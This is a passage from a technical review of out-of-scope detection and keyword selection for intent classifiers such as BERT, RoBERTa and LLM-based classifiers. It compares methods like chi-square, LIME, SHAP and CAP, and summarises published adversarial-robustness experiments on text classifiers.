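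Subject matter seems to be a serious alternative explanation for the Banking77 result. The general questions were collected for an assistant that covers ten domains, and most have nothing to do with banking. A classifier trained only on banking questions could reject many of them because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. "What are age-appropriate money lessons for children" might get high confidence even without the word "age", because it is about money. Banking77 also has the most finely divided intents of the five datasets, and a single word can't identify many of them, yet it shows the largest drop. A classifier that recognises banking language in general would explain this at least as well as one that ties particular words to particular intents.

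The difference in authorship may instead make the drop understate the effect of the keywords. People wrote the in-scope questions in these datasets, so ChatGPT's style might have made its questions easier to tell apart from them. The published figures can't settle this because there is no control set of questions that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions and examples, but without the two required words.

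The reported measures also don't show which intent BERT chose. If "how do i find and locate a lost pet" got high confidence for `find_phone`, the keywords are a likely cause, whereas high confidence for an unrelated intent would suggest a different cause. Counting how often the predicted intent matched the one the keywords came from would have required no new data.

AUROC tended to fall more on datasets where a larger share of the questions passed the label check. Banking77 had the largest share and the largest fall, and HWU64 had the smallest of both. CLINC150 and ATIS were in between on both measures, and only Snips didn't fit the pattern. Perhaps a stricter check leaves mainly questions that are far from every intent, which are easier to reject. Five datasets are too few to confirm this, but testers should be cautious about concluding that HWU64 makes classifiers resistant to keywords.

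### Retraining BERT on the questions

Li and colleagues next added out-of-scope questions to BERT's training data under a new label, "oos". They used 80% of each added set for training and 20% for testing. The confidence score was now the highest probability BERT gave to any real intent, so a question that BERT confidently assigned to "oos" got a low score. The table gives the AUROC on both kinds of question after each kind of training.

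| Dataset | Tested on | In-scope training only | General added | Keyword-built added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | General | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| CLINC150 | Keyword-built | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Banking77 | General | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Banking77 | Keyword-built | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| ATIS | General | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
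| ATIS | Keyword-built | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Snips | General | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Snips | Keyword-built | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| HWU64 | General | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.961 |
| HWU64 | Keyword-built | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

Training on general questions did little to help chatbots handle keyword-built ones. It raised the AUROC from 0.810 to only 0.874 on Banking77 and barely changed it on CLINC150. Training on keyword-built questions raised it to 0.996 on Banking77 and 0.988 on CLINC150.

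These last figures probably overstate how well the retrained model performs, since the training and test questions came from the same generator. BERT could have learned to recognise ChatGPT's phrasing, or the short question form that the instructions required. It had probably also seen the keywords in out-of-scope training questions. Each keyword belongs to four of an intent's ten pairs, so ChatGPT wrote 16 questions with it. If a third of those survived the checks and the split was random, about five remain, four of them in the training data. A high score then shows that BERT can learn not to rely on "hello" and "say" once it has seen them in out-of-scope questions. How it would handle a keyword it had seen only in in-scope questions remains untested.

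Some of the test sets are also tiny. Each contains a fifth of the keyword-built questions, which is about 147 for Banking77, 44 for ATIS and 18 for Snips. The 0.999 for Snips is therefore based on only 18 questions.

Training on keyword-built questions and testing on general ones gives better evidence, because people wrote the general questions and BERT can't improve on them by spotting ChatGPT's style. This training raised the AUROC on general questions from 0.964 to 0.989 for Banking77 and from 0.964 to 0.996 for ATIS. The benefit was small for Snips and negligible for HWU64, where BERT needed both kinds of question in training to do well on both. Li and colleagues caution that no training set can cover everything users might ask.

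Before retraining a bot this way, a developer would also want to know whether BERT still picks the right intent for in-scope questions. AUROC doesn't show this because it compares confidence levels. A bot that has learned to rely less on the word "balance" might now reject some customers' questions about their balance.

### Language models as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier such as BERT, a chatbot builder can give a large language model the list of intents and ask it to choose one or answer "out of scope". This catches many more general out-of-scope questions than a trained classifier does. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training examples, with a RoBERTa model trained on CLINC150, including 250 out-of-scope examples.

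| Classifier | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope questions caught | F1 for out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word counts (TF-IDF) | 90.7% | 36.4% | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0 |

Claude leads partly because it rejects questions more readily. The F1 scores, which also depend on how many rejections were correct, imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope questions and RoBERTa about 10. RoBERTa would also have caught more out-of-scope questions with a lower threshold for rejection, though the figures don't show how many. The language-model classifier in *Agentic Clustering* caught more of the same out-of-scope questions than Claude Haiku did, with fewer false rejections.

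Studies that report only the share caught are hard to interpret for this reason. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested language models on documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories, and notes that a model that rejected every document would score 100%. The paper did not measure how often the models wrongly rejected documents that did belong, and warns that its figures show how readily the models reject documents, not how well they separate the two kinds.

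Results on real users' questions are less impressive, at least for small models. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, used 6,492 questions from a working chatbot with 42 intents. As released, Llama 3.1-8B caught 40.3% of the out-of-scope questions, and after further training it caught 69.8%. In both cases, only about half of the questions it rejected were out of scope. The further training needed no out-of-scope examples because each in-scope question appeared twice, once with three likely intents and its correct answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope".

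Other studies also suggest that language models shouldn't be treated as a single group. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that BERT-based classifiers were the best at out-of-scope detection in conversations between several people, but the worst at generalising on in-scope intents. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024), language models struggled with out-of-scope questions, and did worse when each intent covered a broader range of requests. Small models can struggle even with in-scope questions. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found that none of the 41 models they tested, which had up to 9 billion parameters, reached 80% accuracy on Banking77.

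A tester who wants to repeat the AUROC comparison on a language model first needs a confidence score, and the method used to get it makes a large difference. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tried several methods on eleven models and five datasets, including Banking77 and CLINC150 with an out-of-scope label. Their AUROC measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, unlike the AUROC in the tables above. Asking the model how sure it was, or asking ten times and counting the most common answer, gave average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. Reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words of each label gave 0.74 to 0.77.

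None of these evaluations used keyword-built questions, so the improvement on general questions may not apply to them. A model given the intents' names would probably distinguish a lost pet from a phone. The closest test is NotInject, where GPT-4o raised more false alarms on texts with three suspicious words than on texts with one, but the task is different and the texts' topics changed along with the number of suspicious words.

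Some builders use a small classifier for most questions and call a language model only for doubtful ones, which saves time and money. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per question for RoBERTa and 981 for Claude. In the system that Zaera and colleagues built, DistilBERT answers first, and Llama takes over if the question looks unlike the training data. Questions built from keywords could be a particular problem for such a system, because if the keywords make a question look familiar, it never reaches the language model, even if that model would have handled it well.

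The 2024 study contains an unfinished test of a language model on questions built from keywords. In the second automatic check, GPT-3.5 received a list of intents and linked 4,393 of the 8,172 questions to one of them. Some of those links were correct, and others were presumably the same kind of mistake that BERT makes. Reading a few hundred of the discarded questions by hand would give an estimate of how many links were mistakes.

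## What goes wrong when there are many labels?

### Keywords run out

Li and colleagues tried using ELI5 to read keywords for each of CLINC150's 150 intents from an SVM's weights. They needed five keywords per intent, but after they removed stop words and merged different forms of the same word, 65 intents had fewer than five, so they went back to choosing keywords by counting.

They don't explain why some intents run short of words. An SVM normally gives some weight to almost every word in its vocabulary, so an intent can run short only if the tester takes a limited number of its top words or sets a minimum weight. Stop words and repeated forms of the same word then take up places on the list. Suppose the ten highest-weighted words for `translate` were "say", "in", "how", "spanish", "saying", "do", "french", "you", "says" and "to". Deleting the stop words leaves five, and merging the forms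 of "say" leaves three. A longer list would supply more words, but with smaller weights.

Counting words produces five for any intent whose questions contain at least five different words after the clean-up, though some may be as unspecific as "like" and "going" were for the weather intent. Chi-square or smoothed log-odds would also have filled every list and, unlike counting, they compare labels, but Li and colleagues don't report trying them.

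A keyword of a given weight also raises confidence less when there are more labels to share the probability. If a text's keywords add $s$ to one label's score and the other $N - 1$ labels stay at zero, softmax gives that label

$$p = \frac{e^s}{e^s + N - 1}.$$

Reaching a confidence of 0.9 takes a score of about 2.9 with three labels and 7.2 with 150. If each keyword adds 1.5, that takes two keywords with three labels and five with 150. Training partly offsets this difference, because it keeps raising the weights until the correct labels for most training questions have a high probability. Still, the number of keywords that worked on a small label set may not be enough on a large one.

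### What each extra label costs

A one-vs-rest SVM needs one classifier per label, and Li and colleagues found training slow on CLINC150 and HWU64. Each classifier also trains on very imbalanced data. With 150 intents of equal size, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 99.3% of the time.

LIME has a similar limit. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *LIMEtree* that each of its linear models explains a single label, so explaining several labels requires fitting several models. The extra models don't require more runs of the target classifier, because each run returns the probabilities of all the labels and the same shortened texts can be used for every model. If the linear models use the same words, they also share much of the fitting, because half of the equations depend only on which words were missing.

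Most of the extra computation comes from having more texts to explain. With 100 questions per intent and 5,000 shortened versions of each, three intents require 1.5 million runs and 150 intents require 75 million. At the 2.4 milliseconds per run that Rodrigues and Vas measured for RoBERTa, the smaller job would take one hour and the larger one 50 hours. At the price they give for Claude Haiku, $0.25 per 1,000 questions, the larger job would cost about $18,750. Explaining only 20 questions per intent would cut these figures by four fifths, and running all 512 subsets of a nine-word question instead of 5,000 samples would cut them by even more.

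Reading the results is also a problem. Sokol and Flach object that people have to interpret LIME's model for each label independently and work out themselves how the labels relate. The same word may matter for two labels to different degrees, and neither list shows this. They note that in practice people usually explain only the top two or three labels.

### Easy labels crowd out hard ones

A tester with 150 lists may want to merge them into one ranking of the strongest keywords in the dataset. When choosing a vocabulary, the usual way to do this is to score each word separately for each label and then combine its scores into one number, as Stanford NLP's *Feature selection for multiple classifiers* describes.

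In the toy dataset, the three words with the highest chi-square scores are "card" (18.4), "balance" (17.9) and "lost" (15.0). A tester who kept only these would have two words for `lost_card`, one for `balance` and none for `transfer`, whose highest-scoring word, "money", scores 9.1.

*A Pitfall and Solution in Multi-Class Feature Selection for Text Classification* (Forman, 2004) calls this the siren pitfall. The problem came up at Hewlett-Packard, where standard ways of choosing words failed when sorting millions of technical support documents by topic. To show that it wasn't peculiar to that collection, Forman used 1,800 abstracts of computer science papers, 50 from each of 36 fields, so that no field was disadvantaged by its size.

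Forman scored the words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. A linear SVM trained on the 500 highest-scoring words had an average F1 score of 50%, with large differences between fields. The fields with the lowest F1 scores tended to have few strongly predictive words, and one had none of its best words among the top 75 overall. However, another field had few strongly predictive words but a nearly average F1 score.

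Ranking words by their highest score for any single label still left several of the hardest fields with no word in the top 100. A significance test doesn't help either, because it also takes words from the top of one common scale. In the toy dataset, the usual chi-square cut-off of 10.83 would again leave `transfer` with no words.

To fix this, Forman ranked the words separately for each label, then took the best remaining word from each list in turn. With 500 words chosen this way, the average F1 score rose from 50% to 61.2%. Scores improved for most fields, especially the hard ones, and fell slightly for a few easy ones. Across 19 datasets with 6 to 36 labels, an SVM did better with 100 words chosen this way than with any number chosen by plain information gain.

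These results concern words for training a classifier, but a tester faces the same selection problem. Taking five words per intent, as Li and colleagues did, avoids it. But a hard label's five words may hardly predict it, so it helps to record the scores along with the words. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a classifier that passes a hard label's tests is robust or the keywords were weak.

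### Frequent labels take words that rare labels need

Some labels are hard because they have few examples. Suppose an air-travel chatbot has 21 intents. In its training data, "airline" appears in 30 `airline` questions and 3 `meal` questions, and "meal" appears in 6 `meal` questions and 2 `airline` questions. In the first training step of the simple classifier described earlier, a question that contains both words gets a total pull of 30.0 towards `airline` and only 7.0 towards `meal`. "Meal" is the better clue, but its weight rises less because it appears in far fewer training questions. More training can correct this, since the `meal` questions keep changing the weights for as long as the classifier gets them wrong.

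*Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* reports errors of this kind on ATIS. "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" belongs to `meal`, but a classifier assigned it to `airline`, which has more training examples. BERT similarly assigned a question about types of aircraft at Charlotte airport to `airport`. The next table gives BERT's results for some intents. Precision is the share of the questions BERT assigned to an intent that actually belong to it, and recall is the share of an intent's questions that BERT assigned to it.

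| Intent | Test questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flight` | 632 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `airline` | 38 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| `capacity` | 21 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| `aircraft` | 9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| `meal` | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| `quantity` | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

BERT was 97.2% accurate overall but correctly labeled only two of the six `meal` questions. The `airline` results fit the explanation, because BERT correctly labeled all 38 `airline` questions but wrongly gave that label to about four others. The `aircraft` example is less typical than it sounds, because BERT labeled eight of the nine `aircraft` questions correctly.

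The `quantity` intent looks like a counterexample. It has only three test questions, yet BERT wrongly assigned about nine others to it. Some may have come from `capacity`, ten of whose questions were given other labels, since questions of both kinds probably contain "how many". But the table covers only test questions, and `quantity` may have been more common than `capacity` in training.

This suggests starting with pairs of intents, one rare and one frequent. A real question from the rare intent that contains the frequent intent's keyword makes a good test input, and its correct label is already known.

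### Labels that share their keywords

With more labels, there are also more labels on the same subject. Suppose a chatbot has 150 intents, including `set_alarm` and `query_alarm`, with ten training questions for each. "Alarm" appears in nine questions for each of these two intents and nowhere else. "Check" appears in five `query_alarm` questions, no `set_alarm` questions and 20 questions for other intents. The table gives each word's chi-square score for `query_alarm`.

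| Word | Compared with all 149 other intents | Compared with `set_alarm` only |
|---|---|---|
| "alarm" | 670 | 0 |
| "check" | 143 | 6.7 |

Against all the other intents, "alarm" is by far the better keyword. But it would also rank first for `set_alarm`, so it doesn't distinguish the two intents. Comparing an intent only with the intents most similar to it reveals the words that do.

Which comparison to use depends on the test. For an out-of-scope question, "alarm" is a reasonable choice, because any alarm intent would be an error. The classifier's confidence may be lower than expected, though, because it has to divide the probability between the intents that share the word. To find out whether the classifier confuses the two alarm intents, the tester needs the word "check".

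Banking77 has many intents like these, and Casanueva and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that some of its intents partially overlap. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) traces three errors to the word "card", which is related to both the correct intent, `getting_spare_card`, and the predicted one, `top_up_by_card_charge`. Three errors are only an illustration, but *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (December 2025) looks at shared keywords across the whole dataset.

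The paper used LIME and SHAP to explain how a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, linked Banking77's questions to their intent labels. The two tools' scores had a correlation of 0.8, but both tools estimate a word's effect by leaving words out, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Most intents had distinctive keywords, but some shared many of theirs with other intents. Among the 15 intents that an ordinarily trained classifier got wrong most often, most of the errors were between intents that shared many keywords.

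This doesn't prove that the shared words caused the errors. Intents that share keywords also tend to mean similar things, and a classifier could confuse them for that reason alone. In an earlier experiment, blanking out the words two intents had in common left most of the confusion in place.

### Showing a language model the whole label set

The paper's answer is a scoring method called class-aware attribution prior, or CAP. Like LIME, it hides words and fits a linear model to the results. What it adds is the list of labels:

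1. A prompt gives Llama the task instructions, all the labels and a training text.
2. A program makes 100 versions of the text, hiding either a single word or a random group of up to about half of them.
3. For each version, it records the probability $p$ that Llama gives to the correct label, and converts it to $-1/\ln p$.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts these values from the words still present. The coefficients are the words' scores.

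When Llama is given the whole list of labels, the probability it assigns to the correct one also depends on how well the others fit. In "check my alarm", hiding "check" leaves a text that fits `set_alarm` about as well as `query_alarm`, the correct label, so the probability of `query_alarm` should fall. The conversion in step 3 magnifies falls from a high probability. It turns 0.9 into 9.5, 0.5 into 1.4 and 0.01 into 0.2, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the value by 8.1, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers it by only 1.2.

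The scores describe Llama, so they are not direct evidence about any other classifier. The paper uses them to train another classifier, RoBERTa. RoBERTa learns to predict the labels, while an added loss penalises differences between its own integrated-gradients scores and the supplied ones. The best version used a mixture of CAP scores, LIME scores and integrated-gradients scores from a RoBERTa model trained earlier.

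### How the trained classifiers did on keyword tests

To test the classifiers, the paper combined each intent's CAP scores into a keyword list for that intent. It then paired each intent with others chosen at random (two per intent in Banking77). GPT-4o either added the other intent's keywords to a test question or replaced the question's own keywords with them. The next table shows the results for RoBERTa on Banking77 with the full training data.

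| Scores used in training | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, keyword tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63% | 70.29% | 22.3 points |
| LIME | 92.82% | 75.85% | 17.0 points |
| Integrated gradients | 93.02% | 77.91% | 15.1 points |
| CAP | 93.41% | 78.20% | 15.2 points |
| All three combined | 93.51% | 84.97% | 8.5 points |

The plain model's 22-point drop looks serious, especially because random pairing mostly avoids the hardest cases. Each Banking77 intent has 76 possible partners, so two random draws include the closest one less than 3% of the time.

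But some of the fall may come from swaps that changed the correct label, and the paper doesn't report checking for this. The instructions to GPT-4o also mix up the two intents. Those for adding keywords call for words "from the source class" in one line and a text that still belongs to the "target class" in another, without defining either term. Results for additions alone would be easier to trust, but the paper doesn't report them separately from the swaps.

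The keyword lists came from CAP, so the tests may favour a classifier trained with CAP scores. There is little sign of this when CAP is used alone, since it beats integrated gradients by only 0.3 points. The combined version beats CAP by 6.8 points, but this lead shrinks to 0.8 points when the models have only five training examples per intent. Tests built from another method's keywords would show whether the gain is general.

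Training on all three kinds of score made RoBERTa more robust but also more dependent on a few words. Removing the words that best explained a prediction lowered its confidence by 68%, compared with 57% for the plain model. Keeping only those words lowered it by 24%, compared with 36%. The more robust model presumably relied more on its keywords because they were better ones, but short texts built around them might still fool it.

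The number of labels doesn't determine how far a classifier's score falls. With five training examples per intent, plain RoBERTa lost 13 points on HWU64, 20 on Banking77 and 16 on CLINC150, which has about twice as many intents as either of the others. The paper's comparison of average sentence representations suggests that CLINC150's intents are further apart than Banking77's. But HWU64 also has groups of close intents, and its score fell the least.

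### Explaining several labels at once

Two other methods explain several labels together, which makes shared keywords easier to spot. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces LIME's separate linear models with a single regression tree. The tree branches on whether a part of the input is present, and each end point gives estimated probabilities for several labels. A tester could follow one path to see which label becomes more probable when a word is removed. A tree can also represent words that matter only in combination, which a linear model can't. However, Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on images, and a tree that covered 150 labels would be hard to read.

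In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to explain a classifier's predictions. For a text of $d$ words and a classifier with $C$ labels, the network produces a $d \times C$ table of weights in one pass. A second network, trained alongside it, learns which words to hide, whereas LIME hides them at random. For film reviews, training took 11 minutes, while explaining the texts one by one with LIME took over nine hours.

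In one of their tests, they took the ten words from each text with the highest weights for each label, gave the classifier only those words, and checked whether it predicted that label. On film reviews, which had two labels, it did so at least 98% of the time. So for either label, most reviews contain ten words that are enough to make the classifier predict it.

News articles with four labels were harder. The classifier predicted the intended label 55% to 85% of the time, depending on the label, and two labels shared 9% of their chosen words on average. LIME's words did no better than guessing, at 23% to 27%, and overlapped by 51%. Vo and colleagues suspect their method did worse here because some articles fit more than one topic. Four is the largest number of labels in their text experiments, so how well the method would work on a dataset like Banking77 is unknown.

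### Classifiers with thousands of labels

Some classifiers choose from thousands of labels and give each text several, for instance to tag products in an online shop. In *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, Qaraei and Babbar (2021) attacked two such neural networks, APLC-XLNet and AttentionXML. They used two datasets, one with 13,330 Amazon product categories and one with 30,938 Wikipedia tags.

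One attack was meant to push a correct label out of the classifier's top predictions, and the other to push a wrong label in. Both attacks hid each word in turn to measure how much it affected the chosen label's score, then replaced the most influential words with alternatives generated by BERT. The last column of the table covers only documents that already had a label related to the wrong one, such as "canoeing" when the wrong label was "sailing".

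| Classifier | Dataset | Correct label removed | Wrong label added | Wrong label added, related documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet | Wikipedia | 89.9% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| APLC-XLNet | Amazon | 85.1% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| AttentionXML | Wikipedia | 96.7% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| AttentionXML | Amazon | 84.4% | 2.0% | 12.1% |

Removing a correct label required changing only 0.4% to 2.2% of the words on average, partly because a small drop in rank can be enough. In the examples of one-word changes that Qaraei and Babbar print, the label started in fourth or fifth place and only had to leave the top five.

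Rare labels were the easiest to remove, with a success rate more than 30 points higher than for frequent ones. Giving rare labels more weight in training lowered the success rate for the rarest by 10 to 40 points, but made results somewhat worse for the most frequent labels on Wikipedia.

Keyword-built inputs are closer to the attack that adds a wrong label. Qaraei and Babbar conclude that the classifiers resist this attack, although that fits only two of the four rows well. They attribute the difficulty of adding a label to the size of the vocabulary, because the words that would raise that label's score could be anywhere in it. But the attack used replacements that BERT suggested to suit the sentence, without any list of words associated with the wrong label. A keyword list for each class would narrow the search, so these results don't show how well such a list would work. The attack succeeded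 more often on related documents, which suggests choosing wrong labels that are close to the right one.

### Checking a text against every label

A question is out of scope only if it matches none of the intents, so each added intent is another chance for the label check to fail. Suppose a checker wrongly links an out-of-scope question to each intent 0.5% of the time, independently. It would then wrongly reject 3% of out-of-scope questions if there were 7 intents, 32% if there were 77 and 53% if there were 150.

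Real mistakes aren't independent, and the breadth of the intents matters as well as their number. In the 2024 study, 48% of questions passed when ChatGPT checked them against Snips's seven intents, and 51% passed when it checked them against CLINC150's 150. One Snips intent covers all requests about the weather, so fewer questions fall outside it than would fall outside a narrow intent.

People also find long lists of labels difficult. Li and colleagues chose not to have crowd workers check questions against 150 intents because they expected the workers to make mistakes. Even specialists disagree about similar intents. In *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, three people trained in linguistics or English chose intents for ATIS questions after seeing only a few key words from each. Given "show Lufthansa flights", two of the three chose `airline`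 instead of the official answer, `flight`.

Sometimes the dataset's own labels are in doubt. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes that other researchers have criticised the accuracy of some of Banking77's labels. If two intents overlap, a question can belong to both, and then a test input designed to check whether the classifier confuses them has no single correct answer.

Older language models got worse at spotting out-of-scope questions as the list of labels grew. In *Beyond the Known* (2024), ChatGPT did best on Banking77 with five intents and got steadily worse as more were added. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* ran a controlled test. It started with 20 narrow intents, merged some into broader ones, and gave the models between one and five intents at a time. Both more intents and broader intents made out-of-scope questions harder to detect, and the effect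 was larger for the language models than for a small trained classifier.

Newer models handle long lists of labels better. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all 150 CLINC150 intents, and it classified 89.2% of in-scope questions correctly. When they split the intents into two lists of 75, it classified about 94% correctly on each. Much of that difference may come from the option of answering "out of scope", because Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope questions when it had the full list.

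Those results give a rough idea of how well Claude would check labels. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 questions, half of which are out of scope. Claude would keep about 428 of those 500, since it caught 85.6% of out-of-scope questions, and would wrongly keep about 18 of the 500 that belong to an intent. About 4% of the finished set would have the wrong label. This figure could be higher in practice, because the rates come from ordinary questions, and questions built around an intent's keywords are harder to judge.

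Shortening the list of labels is another option. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, every language model tested detected out-of-scope messages better when it had fewer labels to consider. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* reduces the list to one. The language model first picks the closest intent, with no option to answer "out of scope", and a program then compares the question with that intent's training examples. This improved out-of-scope detection by more than 5% for Mistral-7B, a small language model.

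A tester could use the same two steps by having a language model name the two or three intents closest to the question and a person compare the question with only those. The person then reads at most three definitions instead of 150, but won't notice if the question belongs to an intent the model left out.

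## Which selection method finds the words that matter, and how can a tester prove it?

The table compares the main ways of choosing keywords, for texts of n words.

| Method | Data and access needed | Runs of the target classifier | What it measures | Stability | Separates similar labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Labelled texts | None | The data | Same result every time, but scores for rare words depend on a few texts | Only if the tester compares a label with its closest neighbours |
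| Linear weights | Labelled texts | None, or one per text if the stand-in learns from the target's predictions | The data, or an approximation of the target | Changes with regularisation and with words that occur together | Partly, since one-vs-rest compares a label with all the others at once |
| Deletion scores | Label probabilities | n + 1 per text | The target | Same result every time, but misses overlapping words | Yes, if the tester scores the gap between two labels |
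| LIME or SHAP | Label probabilities | Often thousands per text, or $2^n$ for every subset | The target | LIME and sampled SHAP vary between runs | Yes, in the same way |
| Gradients | The network's internals | 1 to 300 per text, each with a gradient | The target | Same result for the same network and settings | Yes, in the same way |

The gap between two labels' probabilities matters when the labels share a keyword. Suppose a classifier gives "check my alarm" a probability of 0.80 for `query_alarm` and 0.15 for `set_alarm`. Removing "check" changes these to 0.45 and 0.50, and removing "alarm" changes them to 0.20 and 0.04. The probability of `query_alarm` falls by 0.60 without "alarm" and by 0.35 without "check", so scoring words by that fall alone ranks "alarm" first. Scoring them by the fall in the gap ranks "check" first, because the gap starts at 0.65 and falls by 0.70 without "check"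 but by 0.49 without "alarm".

A few experiments have run two or more methods on the same task. Most tested how much a prediction depends on words already in a text, which is only indirect evidence about words a tester might put in a new text.

### Frequency against attention in MASKER

In *MASKER* (2020), Moon, Mo and colleagues wanted classifiers to rely less on keywords. In their example, a classifier with a label for the company Apple should not apply it to "I ate an apple this morning". They chose keywords in different ways and retrained BERT with each list.

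Their frequency method joins all of a label's texts into one long document and gives each word the score

$$\Big(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{n_w}{n_{\max}}\Big)\ln\frac{C}{C_w}.$$

Here $n_w$ is the word's count under the label, $n_{\max}$ is the count of the label's most frequent word, $C$ is the number of labels and $C_w$ is the number of labels whose texts contain the word. The attention method trains BERT normally, then adds up each word's attention weights over the training texts. Both methods produce one list for the whole dataset, with ten times as many keywords as labels.

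The retraining adds two penalties to the usual loss:

1. The program hides each keyword with a probability of 50%, and BERT has to predict the hidden words from the rest of the text. This rewards it for using context.
2. The program hides each of the other words with a probability of 90%, which leaves little but keywords. BERT then pays a penalty of $\sum_i \frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{1/C}{p_i}$ for favouring any label. With three labels, probabilities of 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 cost 1.26, while equal probabilities cost nothing.

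Moon and colleagues trained BERT on a quarter of the 50 product categories in a set of Amazon reviews and treated the rest as out of scope. The AUROC was 0.806 without either penalty, and the table shows it with one penalty at a time.

| Keywords chosen by | Predicting hidden keywords | Penalty for confidence without context |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Frequency | 0.813 | 0.825 |
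| Attention | 0.833 | 0.826 |

Attention keywords scored 0.020 higher than frequency keywords with the first penalty and the same with the second. With both penalties, attention keywords reached 0.855, but the paper doesn't give this figure for the other two lists.

The frequency method was also a weak baseline because its formula favours rare words, as PMI does. It chose words such as "305" and "forerunner", while attention chose "watch" and "chips". With 50 labels, a word that occurs once, under a single label, scores about 0.5 × ln 50 = 1.96. A word half as common as the label's most frequent word, but shared by ten labels, scores 0.75 × ln 5 = 1.21. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about chi-square or smoothed log-odds.

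Moon and colleagues also trained sentiment classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another, which gives 12 comparisons between the keyword lists. Random keywords beat the frequency keywords in eight of the 12 and the attention keywords in five. Much of the benefit in those tests seems to come from hiding words, regardless of which ones.

### LIME against removing one word at a time

Because LIME can detect overlapping words that deletion scores miss, one might expect it to guide an attack better. The evidence is mixed.

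In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. Their program ranks a text's words, then replaces or removes them in that order, keeping several altered versions as it goes, until enough of them change the label. They tried two ranking methods, LIME with 500 samples and a deletion score computed by masking one word at a time. The overall score in the table is the success rate multiplied by two measures of similarity to the original text. BiLSTM is an older recurrent network.

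| Task and classifier | Score, LIME | Score, masking | Queries, LIME | Queries, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, BiLSTM | 0.751 | 0.764 | 2,597 | 1,549 |
| News bias, BiLSTM | 0.891 | 0.903 | 1,529 | 666 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.538 | 0.687 | 16,343 | 5,947 |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.804 | 0.779 | 5,520 | 733 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.811 | 557 | 112 |
| COVID-19 posts, RoBERTa, wide search | 0.486 | 0.585 | 9,714 | 5,505 |
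| COVID-19 posts, RoBERTa, narrow search | 0.550 | 0.532 | 1,858 | 973 |

LIME was clearly ahead in only two of the seven rows, and it always took more queries. On the COVID-19 posts, which method did better depended on the search width, so these scores don't measure ranking quality alone.

The success rates also include texts whose correct label may have changed. People who read a sample of the attack's output, mostly fact-checking texts aimed at RoBERTa, found that 7% of the texts kept their original meaning, 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. In one sentence about the band Rage Against the Machine, the attack replaced "together" with "pants".

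*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with a simpler attack that replaces words one at a time. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy after masking | Accuracy after LIME | Queries, masking | Queries, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
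| Fake news articles | 885 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 1,558 | 2,981 |
| Film reviews | 215 | 11.4% | 4.1% | 454 | 742 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 273 | 352 |
| AG news items | 43 | 10.6% | 16.2% | 213 | 387 |

Here LIME did better than masking on the two sets of longer texts. This may be because long texts repeat the same evidence, so removing one word changes the prediction little. LIME's lead on fake news may also come partly from changing more words, 4.0% compared with 1.1% for the masking attack.

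The rumour result seems to contradict this. Rumour threads average 146 words, and LIME did worst on them, with a success rate of 70% compared with 90% for masking. LIME's scores vary a lot between runs, but too few samples may not explain the gap. Gao and colleagues used only 742 queries per film review in total, so their LIME can't have had many more samples than the one tested on rumours. The gap could be due to chance. Fazla and colleagues call their comparison small-scale, and they tested other settings on 10 to 30 texts. If they used that many rumours, a gap of 20 points would be two to six texts.

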